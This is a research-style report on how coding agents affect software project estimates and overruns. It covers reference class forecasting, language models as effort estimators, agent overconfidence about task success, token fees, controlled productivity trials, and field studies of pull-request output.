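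Real overruns usually include both coding and other work. If planners get the speedup they expect, the overrun falls only when coding makes up a larger share of the extra work than of the original estimate. In the example, the overrun stays at 30% if coding is 30% of the extra work. The two shares may be close on many projects, since effort and code grew by similar percentages on the US military projects that Long studied.

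A project with a higher percentage overrun can still be better value. In the 37.5% case, the sponsor pays for 110 person-weeks instead of 130. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting the budget might reasonably prefer to work without the agent, but the sponsor should prefer to use it.

The 10% case is unlikely to last. Some companies will probably report something like it, and it looks like the best evidence that agents cure overruns, but once planners have seen a few projects finish early, they will lower their estimates, or a sponsor or competing bidder will do it for them. Some of the saving may also disappear before then, because work tends to expand to fill the time allowed. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) plots 112 tasks from the development of the video game *Star Citizen*, whose makers published their internal estimates. Most tasks ran over, but a cluster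 took exactly as long as estimated, which Shore, a software consultant, considers a classic sign of work growing to meet its estimate.

Shore points out that people who expect to use AI, and believe it helps, give smaller estimates. If a team's estimates fall in proportion to the time its work takes, its overruns will not change, and a company that judges AI by those overruns may wrongly conclude that the tool did not speed up work. Shore recommends collecting the estimate first, then deciding at random whether the task will use AI.

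Finally, suppose agents halve both the cost and the estimate of every project. A project that would have cost $1.8 million against an estimate of $1 million now costs $900,000 against $500,000, and the overrun is still 80%. The same holds for every other project, so the median, mean and fat tail of percentage overruns would not change, even though projects would waste less money. A similar fall in both costs and estimates may partly explain why Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in overruns between 2002 and 2014, although their data cannot confirm it.

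### Reference class forecasting

If estimates are usually too low, planners can correct them by looking at how similar projects turned out, without trying to find the mistake in the plan. Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure, reference class forecasting, which builds on Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. It has four steps:

1. Choose a group of completed projects similar to the new one. This is the reference class. It has to be large enough to show the spread of results, but not so broad that the projects have little in common.
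2. Divide each project's actual cost by the estimate on which its sponsor approved it, and sort the ratios.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, and find the ratio that only that share of past projects exceeded.
4. Multiply the new estimate by that ratio.

Suppose a company has ten similar projects whose ratios of actual to estimated cost were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 5.0, and a new project estimated at $1 million. Half the old projects had ratios below 1.25, so a sponsor who accepts an even chance of an overrun should budget $1.25 million. Only two of the ten exceeded 1.6, so a sponsor who accepts a 20% risk should budget $1.6 million. No sensible budget would cover a repeat of the worst project, and with a fat-tailed distribution, a future overrun could easily be larger than any of these ten.

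The method's main strength is that it works without anyone understanding why past projects overran. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the ratios alone whether they still apply. Each ratio reflects how people estimated and how they worked, and coding agents are changing both.

In the worked example, a correction based on the company's history would multiply the new estimate of 80 person-weeks by 1.3, giving 104. If the extra work is not coding, the project takes 110, so the old ratio is still a good guide. If the speedup is also only 1.2x, the project takes 125, so 104 is too low but much closer than 80. If the extra work is all coding, the project takes 90, and 104 is slightly further off than the uncorrected 80. If planners never lowered their estimate, the correction gives 130 for a project that takes 110. Correcting with an old reference class therefore helps most when planners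 have been optimistic about AI, and can make forecasts worse when they have been cautious.

A new reference class will take time to build. The public-sector projects that Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied lasted 35 months on average, and a project of that length finishing in late 2026 would have started around the end of 2023, before most developers had used a coding agent. The first completed projects that used agents throughout will mostly be small or have gone well, because large or troubled projects take longer, and agents will have changed by the time those finish.

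Planners could split the estimate, using the old ratios for work that agents have barely changed, such as approvals, contracts and training, and recent results for the coding. A team can collect a useful record of coding tasks in weeks. Splitting the estimate seems better than ignoring history or trusting it completely, but it can't replace a record of whole projects, because task records leave out work that nobody thought to list and faults that spread from one part of a system to another.

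### Language models as estimators

AI could also help more directly, by producing better estimates. Almost all the evidence so far is about single tasks. It suggests that language models estimate about as well as earlier automatic methods and somewhat worse than developers who know the project.

The most useful test compares estimates with time actually spent. Anthropic took 1,000 tasks from open-source projects for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the real duration, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the title and description of each. On a scale where 1 means the tasks are in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship, the model's estimates scored 0.44 and the developers' scored 0.50, a difference Anthropic calls slight. On a second measure, which reflects the proportional size of the differences as well as the order, the gap was wider, with the model at 0.46 and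 the developers at 0.67. The model was at a disadvantage because the developers also knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Because long tasks add the most to a project's total time, a plan built from such estimates could look reasonable task by task and still be too low overall.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a better match. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had a model read records of coding-agent sessions and estimate how long a person would have needed without AI. The estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates on average, with a correlation of 0.83. But there were only 34 samples, and the model was estimating completed work instead of forecasting. Its estimates were also compared with people's guesses instead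 of measured times, so they could match perfectly and still be just as optimistic.

The same objection applies to research on story points, the scores that many software teams give to tasks instead of hours. A team might give a small fix 1 point and a large feature 13, but the scale applies only within that team. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could guess the points that developers had assigned on 16 projects. Without examples, the average correlation between the models' guesses and the developers' points ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. The best two models did better than earlier systems trained on 80% of each project's data. Five examples from the project raised the highest correlation to 0.45. These results probably understate what the best models can do, because two of the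 four were small, cheap models and the experiment limited all answers to around 20 tokens (fragments of words), which left little room to reason.

The accuracy of AI estimates seems to depend a great deal on knowledge of the particular project. In *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025) tested a small open model before and after further training on a project's past tasks. On one project, its average error fell from 7.4 points to 1.2. The trained version beat earlier methods on three of four projects, all except the one with the fewest tasks (73). In a separate trial, 12 participants with development experience estimated tasks together with AI agents, and two thirds of them said the agents helped the group agree. This suggests that agents may help in estimation meetings, but it doesn't show that they make the estimates more accurate.

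Models do have the advantage of being more consistent than people. The professionals Jørgensen and Grimstad studied often strayed far from their own earlier estimates when they saw a task again. Claude's estimates for the same conversations still had a correlation of about 0.9 when Anthropic reworded its instructions. Less noise would weaken the winner's curse. But if all the bidders use the same model, they may all be wrong by the same amount, and the buyer won't have a high bid as a sign that the others are too low.

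### How well agents predict their own success

A plan that gives work to agents depends on how many tasks they will complete, as well as how long each one takes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict whether they will succeed. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems that typically require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, partway through, and after seeing the finished code.

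| Model | Predicted before starting | Predicted from finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 27% |

All three models were far too confident at both points. Suppose a manager gives 20 tasks like these to GPT-5.2-Codex and believes the 73% figure. The manager will expect about 15 to succeed and plan for people to finish the other five, but only seven will succeed, leaving 13 for people to finish. If each failed task takes a person two days, the plan will be 16 person-days short.

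The estimates were also poor at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from those that would fail. When one success was compared with one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before starting gave the success the higher chance 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its estimates after seeing the finished code appeared slightly worse, at 58%, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Confidence usually fell partway through an attempt, but it fell by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

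Kaddour and colleagues got better results by telling the judging agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. This lowered Claude's average prediction from 61% to 47%, still well above 27%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction based on known results worked even better, removing nearly all of the average error. This is much like reference class forecasting. A manager who knows that an agent completes 35% of one kind of task should plan on 35%, whatever the agent predicts. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which tasks will fail, and it has to be redone for every new model.

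These results probably overstate the problem for everyday work. The judging agents could read the code but not run it, whereas an agent on a real project can run the tests and often find out that it has failed. The tasks were also hard for those models, and newer models that solve more of them will be less overconfident if their predictions stay the same. The risk remains for work without good tests, where a manager may have only the agent's report that it has finished.

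### AI usage fees

Coding agents also add a cost that older budgets did not include. AI companies increasingly charge by the token for the text a model reads and writes. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so longer attempts cost more, and the customer pays even if an attempt fails.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed by a factor of 30. The more expensive runs didn't reliably produce better results, and in them agents often kept viewing and editing the same files.

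Neither people nor the agents could predict token use well. Tasks that experts expected to take longer did use more tokens, but the relationship was weak. About 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to inspect the code and predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was never above 0.39, and every model's predictions were too low. *TokenCast* (2026) proposes updating the forecast while the agent works, which should be easier because the agent has already used some of the tokens. This would help a manager stop an expensive run, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to approve a budget before the project starts.

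Over a whole project, much of this variation should average out. If the fee for a typical task varies by 50% around its mean, and the tasks vary independently, the total for 400 tasks will vary by about 2.5%. Errors that affect every task do not average out. These include predictions that are always too low, a change in price, and developers using the agent much more than planned.

Uber seems to have had the last of these problems. Its engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by late April, according to a report in The Information summarized in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026). At that pace, Uber would have spent about three times its budget over the year. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The same article cites a finding by the payments company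 Ramp that the businesses using AI most heavily spend around $7,500 per employee a month.

These sums are large enough to matter in the worked example. If a person-week costs $4,000, the estimate of 80 person-weeks comes to $320,000. Fees would add about $28,000 at Uber's limit and about $138,000 at Ramp's figure. A sponsor who budgeted for the lower rate and paid the higher one would overrun by 32% even if nobody worked longer than planned. The agent saves 20 person-weeks of coding, worth $80,000, so at the higher rate the project would cost more than it would have without AI, though it might finish sooner. Ramp's figure is an average for unusually heavy users, and most projects presumably pay much less.

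Fees are only part of the cost of using agents. A review by Bhati (2026) also lists computing time for tests, security checks, human review and rework. It cites a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, in which 98% of respondents said they now manage AI costs, up from 31% two years earlier.

The most extreme case so far is an Amazon project to match author records with product listings. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, based on Financial Times reporting, reports that the project went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and the finished system didn't work. Two other projects overspent by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon called these isolated examples, and the amounts are tiny relative to its revenue.

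OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* attributes the unplanned spending to attempts to use AI models for tasks that conventional programs used to do. The author-matching project was not a case of an agent writing software, but The Next Web describes a mechanism that applies to coding agents too. A faulty conventional program often crashes and someone fixes it, whereas a badly configured AI job can keep repeating the same request, and the first sign of trouble may be the monthly invoice. A coding agent that retries a failing task all weekend could run up a bill in the same way.

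Unlike most causes of overruns, this one has a simple technical fix, a spending limit that stops the job automatically. Amazon's engineers are building such limits. But when an agent reaches the limit halfway through a task, the project manager has to approve more money, give the task to a person or drop the feature. Some of the overrun may therefore become a delay or a missing feature instead of a larger bill.

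## Trials that time developers with and without AI

A plan that assumes a 3x speedup will go badly over budget if the real speedup is 1.2x, so it matters how much time AI tools save. The most direct way to measure this is a trial that randomly assigns which people or tasks get the tool. In early trials, coding assistants saved a lot of time on small assigned exercises. In early 2025, AI made experienced developers slower when they worked on code they knew well. By the end of that year it was probably saving similar developers some time, but the researchers who measured this do not trust their own figure. There seems to be no reliable figure yet for the agents of late 2026.

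### Early trials of coding assistants

Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took about 56% less time, a speedup of 2.3x. In a trial inside Google, Elise Paradis and colleagues (2024) found that developers with AI took 21% less time, a speedup of 1.27x. Thomas Weber and colleagues (2024) looked at success instead of time, and found that people with AI tools met 65% more of their tasks' requirements.

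As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, all three trials used artificial tasks. Such tasks usually need little knowledge of existing code. The web server was especially easy for AI because the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The developers could also see the automatic tests their program had to pass, which gave them a much clearer target than most real projects do.

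Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead, in field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks stayed the same size, each took about 21% less time on average, the same reduction as at Google. But the researchers counted pull requests as tasks, and developers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

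The gains also varied by company and seniority. Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

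### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and Rush work at METR, which ran its trial with exactly this kind of senior developer. They recruited 16 people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had worked on it for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

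1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

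The developers defined each task before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the work differently afterwards. On tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure comes from a regression that corrects for this.

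Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought it took 80 minutes with AI, when it really took 119. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%, although Becker and colleagues paid them for accuracy.

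The developers were otherwise reasonably good at estimating. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and that kind of mistake leads directly to overruns. Suppose a team correctly expects some work to take 100 hours without AI, cuts the estimate by 24% to 76 hours because it will use AI, and then takes 119 hours. It has overrun by 57% solely because it misjudged the effect of AI.

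### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine.

One of the five is overconfidence. The developers were free to stop using AI when it slowed them down, but they did not notice that it had. Another is that they already knew the code very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, and several found AI most useful for things they had never done before. One of them thought AI had saved him three hours when he first used a particular feature of the version-control system Git.

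The other three are limitations of the AI. It performed poorly on such large and complex projects, and sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers pick up over years, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it. Finally, its output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code.

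The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the results. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

Some of the explanations with unclear evidence would make the slowdown look less bad. Developers wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the forecast size of the task, so they may have been doing more than the task required. However, this difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. AI may also have made the work less tiring. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something out of it. Developers might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier, but this does not help the project's schedule.

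Becker and colleagues found little evidence that the experiment had gone wrong in the more obvious ways. Most developers used leading models, and only 3 of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when it was forbidden. Unfamiliarity with Cursor does not seem to explain the result either, since developers who used a similar editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. These comparisons all rest on small groups, so they can suggest causes better than they can prove them.

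### Objections to the 2025 result

The most obvious objection is the small sample. The trial had only 16 developers, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. Realistic trials often have this problem. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft, notes that studies have fewer participants when developers bring their own work, and mentions another study with only 19.

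The setting was also unusual. Few professional developers have spent five years on the same code, and many projects are newer, smaller and less strict about quality. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result is compatible with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. Headlines overstated how much the result contradicts the early trials, since Cui and colleagues had also found little benefit for senior developers.

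The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, reported their own times, and chose the order of the tasks. Some said they used AI more than was sensible because they were in an experiment. These are real weaknesses, but developers who believed AI was saving them time had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long they took with it.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against some critics' claim that the developers were slower because they hadn't learned to use the tool, though hundreds of hours of practice might still make a difference.

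The most important objection to this trial now is that its tools are out of date. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) stresses that the agent had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively, rather than letting it work on its own. An agent that can finish an hour's work unsupervised leaves the developer free to do something else, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to what agents do today. The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured may have changed less, because it depends on human judgement as well as on the tool, but nobody seems to have tested this on the same people since.

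### The follow-up and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, more developers and much the same procedure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

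Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest that AI saved time, but a small slowdown is also possible.

| Trial | Work | Result with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Small web server | 56% less time | 2.3x |
| Google, 2024 | Set task | 21% less time | 1.27x |
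| Cui and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests | 1.26x at most, if extra pull requests are partly split work |
| METR, early 2025 | Own open-source tasks | 19% more time | 0.84x |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Own open-source tasks | 18% less time | 1.22x |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Own open-source tasks | 4% less time | 1.04x |

AI seems to have gone from clearly slowing the returning developers down to usefully speeding them up in less than a year, although the intervals for the two trials overlap slightly and six of the original 16 developers did not return. The estimated saving was smaller for the new developers, which is puzzling because their projects were smaller and newer. If large, mature projects were a major reason for the slowdown in the first trial, AI should have helped the new developers more. The difference could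 be due to chance or to the problems that led METR to call the data unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

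Developers who ran agents in the background were also hard to time. They often worked on something else while an agent did a task, and then did not know how much time to report for the agent's task.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI refuse to take part | Too low |
| Developers hold back tasks they do not want to do without AI | Too low |
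| Developers drop tasks after the coin flip forbids AI | Too low, if the dropped tasks would have taken longest |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Too low if they report all the time that passes; too high if they leave out time spent checking on the agent |
| The finished work differs in quality | Too low if AI leads to more tests and documentation; too high if the code is worse |
| Developers choose tasks that suit AI | Too high as a guide to their usual work |

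METR states the direction of the bias only for the refusals and the held-back tasks. The other directions follow from how each problem works. METR concludes that the true saving is probably at least as large as its estimates, and that developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR also says that the bias is limited because these choices affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But the bias could still be large, because a few tasks can account for most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI saves 27.5% of the time across all ten, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

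This kind of trial will be hard to run again. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* also says that people's reluctance to work without AI makes new comparison data hard to collect. METR has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks are randomized, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part. As of late August 2026, METR's list of publications did not include a redesigned trial of developers' everyday work.

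### Speed and value in METR's survey and transcripts

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's beliefs. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. When METR asked how much longer their work would have taken without AI, the median answer was 3x. It also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

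These answers can both be right, because people do different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's old work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. If the engineer keeps working eight hours a day and writes four documents and eight pull requests, that work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a speedup of 1.5x. The gain in value is somewhere between these figures, since the extra pull requests are useful but probably less so than the first four.

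The difference grows as AI gets faster. In METR's example, if a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the speedup is 1.67x on the old work and 3x on the new work, and the gain in value is 2.24x. Some of the new work may be worth very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard that nobody would have paid a person to build.

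For overruns, the speedup on work developers would have done without AI matters most. Sponsors usually approve a particular list of things to build, and adding features does not bring the finishing date forward. Developers asked how much faster AI makes them may say 3x, when the speedup on the approved list is well below 2x.

The survey answers are probably too high even as estimates of value. METR's own staff, who know best how far people overestimated AI in the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. Only two had public work it could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

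Looking back at March 2025, survey respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3x for the gain in value. Developers in the first trial believed at the time that AI saved them 20% of their time, a similar speedup of 1.25x, but they were actually slower with it. Most survey respondents did different work, so they may well have been right about themselves. Still, the trial result is a reason to discount their estimate of 2x for March 2026 and their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

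METR's analysis of coding-agent transcripts gave even higher figures, ranging from about 1.5x to 13x depending on the person. It covered 5,305 sessions in which seven of METR's technical staff used the agent Claude Code in January 2026. For each person, METR divided a language model's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent with the agent. It measured that time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

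METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did, and staff do their own specialized work faster than a typical engineer would. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. For one person whose pull requests METR examined, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time saved and spent. The figures may also leave out time spent reading the agent's code without typing.

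The sessions also cover only the work people chose to do with the agent. Suppose someone spends four hours a day coding at 4x and four hours in meetings. METR calculates that this person does the equivalent of 20 hours of work in 8, a gain of 2.5x. But if a normal day before AI was split the same way, its work would now take five hours, a speedup of only 1.6x.

In the transcripts, the person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at the same time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Both trials probably missed this, because timing one task after another doesn't measure the extra output from parallel agents. The value of that output is less clear, because people may give the additional agents less important tasks.

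### What reviews of the evidence find

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 results from 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomized. Because the studies measured different things, the researchers divided each difference between working with and without AI by the standard deviation of results in that study. The average benefit was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If a task takes 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 50, this effect would save about 17 minutes.

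The effect varied widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not statistically different from zero, but only three studies took place in companies, so the benefit there could be substantial or nonexistent. Studies with a lower risk of bias also tended to find smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), although this difference could be due to chance.

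Maier and colleagues found that the combined estimate did not grow as they added newer studies up to 2025, and suggest that better models may not drive productivity gains. The evidence for this is weak because a running average still contains all the old studies and so changes slowly, and many of the studies tested older assistants such as Copilot. If later studies used more realistic tasks, that could also have hidden an improvement in the tools. Laboratory results are also a poor basis for estimating a real project.

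Results also depend on how researchers measure productivity. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. The evidence was too varied for them to calculate an average effect, so they counted how often AI seemed to help. Of 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% were negative. Of 77 based on objective measures, 55% were positive and 14% were negative.

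Some of this difference may come from how the survey questions are worded. People who disagree that AI improves their productivity might mean that it makes no difference or that it makes things worse. Researchers have also paid little attention to the conditions that change the result. Wittig and colleagues counted 44 such conditions, including experience and task complexity, across the 27 papers that studied productivity directly, and 21 of those conditions appeared only in METR's 2025 paper.

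### Newer trials of agents

Few trials have tested agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) noted that the productivity studies it reviewed were all about tools that complete code or answer questions.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) reports a small comparison in which developers at a company finished fewer robotics tasks with an agent than without AI on two separate days. With the agent they finished 3 of 12 tasks on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, compared with 9 of 12 and 5 of 9 without AI. The developer with the most AI experience was the only one to finish a task with the agent on the second day, while the most experienced robotics engineer finished none. The main difficulty that day was explaining the task to the agent, rather than errors in its code. The comparison involved too few people and too specialized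 a field to show much about software in general, but it is a warning that an agent can do badly in a field its user knows well.

Trials can also measure how well developers understand the material. In a randomized trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that those with AI help scored lower on a test of understanding. The exception was developers who used AI for explanations instead of letting it do the work. A team that saves an hour by letting AI do the work may lose time later, when someone has to change code that nobody on the team understands.

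### From a task to a project

A project can overrun even if every task in it goes faster. METR's developers picked tasks they already understood, kept most of them to about two hours, and did not count time spent reviewing other people's work or discussing designs. A trial like this cannot show what happens when a customer changes its mind, two finished parts do not fit together, or everyone is waiting for an approval. Timing also stops soon after the code passes review, so faults that appear months later do not count. The worst overruns may come from faults that spread through a whole system, and even a large sample of isolated tasks could miss those faults completely.

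A trial would have to follow whole projects to capture these things. The closest so far studied researchers instead of software developers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen researchers, who had not yet adopted coding agents, access to Claude Code for two months. After six months they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

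The agent may still have helped people finish projects. Six months is a short time for a social-science paper, and many people in the control group used AI too. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the others, so the two groups worked in fairly similar ways. But the trial does show how a tool can increase the number of projects people begin well before it increases the number they finish. Software companies may have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that gains in coding at 718 firms only partly became gains in software output.

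## Whether more code becomes more finished software

Unlike trials of single tasks, field studies follow whole teams for months, so they can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. All four large field studies of coding agents found that developers produced more pull requests. The two that also measured finished software found a much smaller increase in it, or no detectable increase. Pass-through, the share of a gain in coding output that appears as a gain in finished software, has probably been at most about half so far.

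Developers and agents save their code in small steps called commits, then put one or more commits into a pull request. Once it passes review, someone merges it into the shared code, and the team later puts a batch of merged changes into use as a release. Many companies also track work in a system such as Jira, where an issue is a single piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and an epic is a feature or small project that contains many issues.

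### Merged pull requests at two companies

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two command-line agents that take typed instructions in a text window. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* compares the engineers who used them in the week of 5 January with a forecast of what they would have done without the tools, based on colleagues who never used either one. Over the next 16 weeks the early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect.

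These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is only what newer agents added to the effect of older AI tools. It may be too high for the average engineer, because people who try a tool in its first week often have the most use for it. The researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a second company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier rate. By then the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

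AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a group that had not. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 1.5x. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the firm at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better AI or from something else. Two stricter versions of the method gave an average effect of adoption of only 14–18%, though the researchers think these estimates understate a gain that grows with use.

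A target for pull requests encourages developers to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. However, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% on code projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Large projects that replace or connect old systems may therefore gain less than average.

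Conditions at both companies probably favoured agents. The firm studied by He and colleagues paid for AI tools without limit, and they treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes a less encouraging pattern in data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests for software teams. Across 28 million test runs, activity was high on branches, the separate copies where developers work on changes, but flat or falling on the main shared code.

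Neither company study measures how many features the developers finished. More merged pull requests could mean more finished features, or just more changes per feature.

### Completed issues and epics at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton follow the work further, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The study compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

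| Outcome | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Completed issues and epics | No significant change | No significant change |

All three coding gains from agents are statistically significant, while for assistants only the rise in commits is. The estimates for issues and epics are slightly positive, and for agents they rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. The share of the gain in pull requests that reached finished work could therefore be anywhere from zero, if output did not rise, to about half, if it rose by close to 12%.

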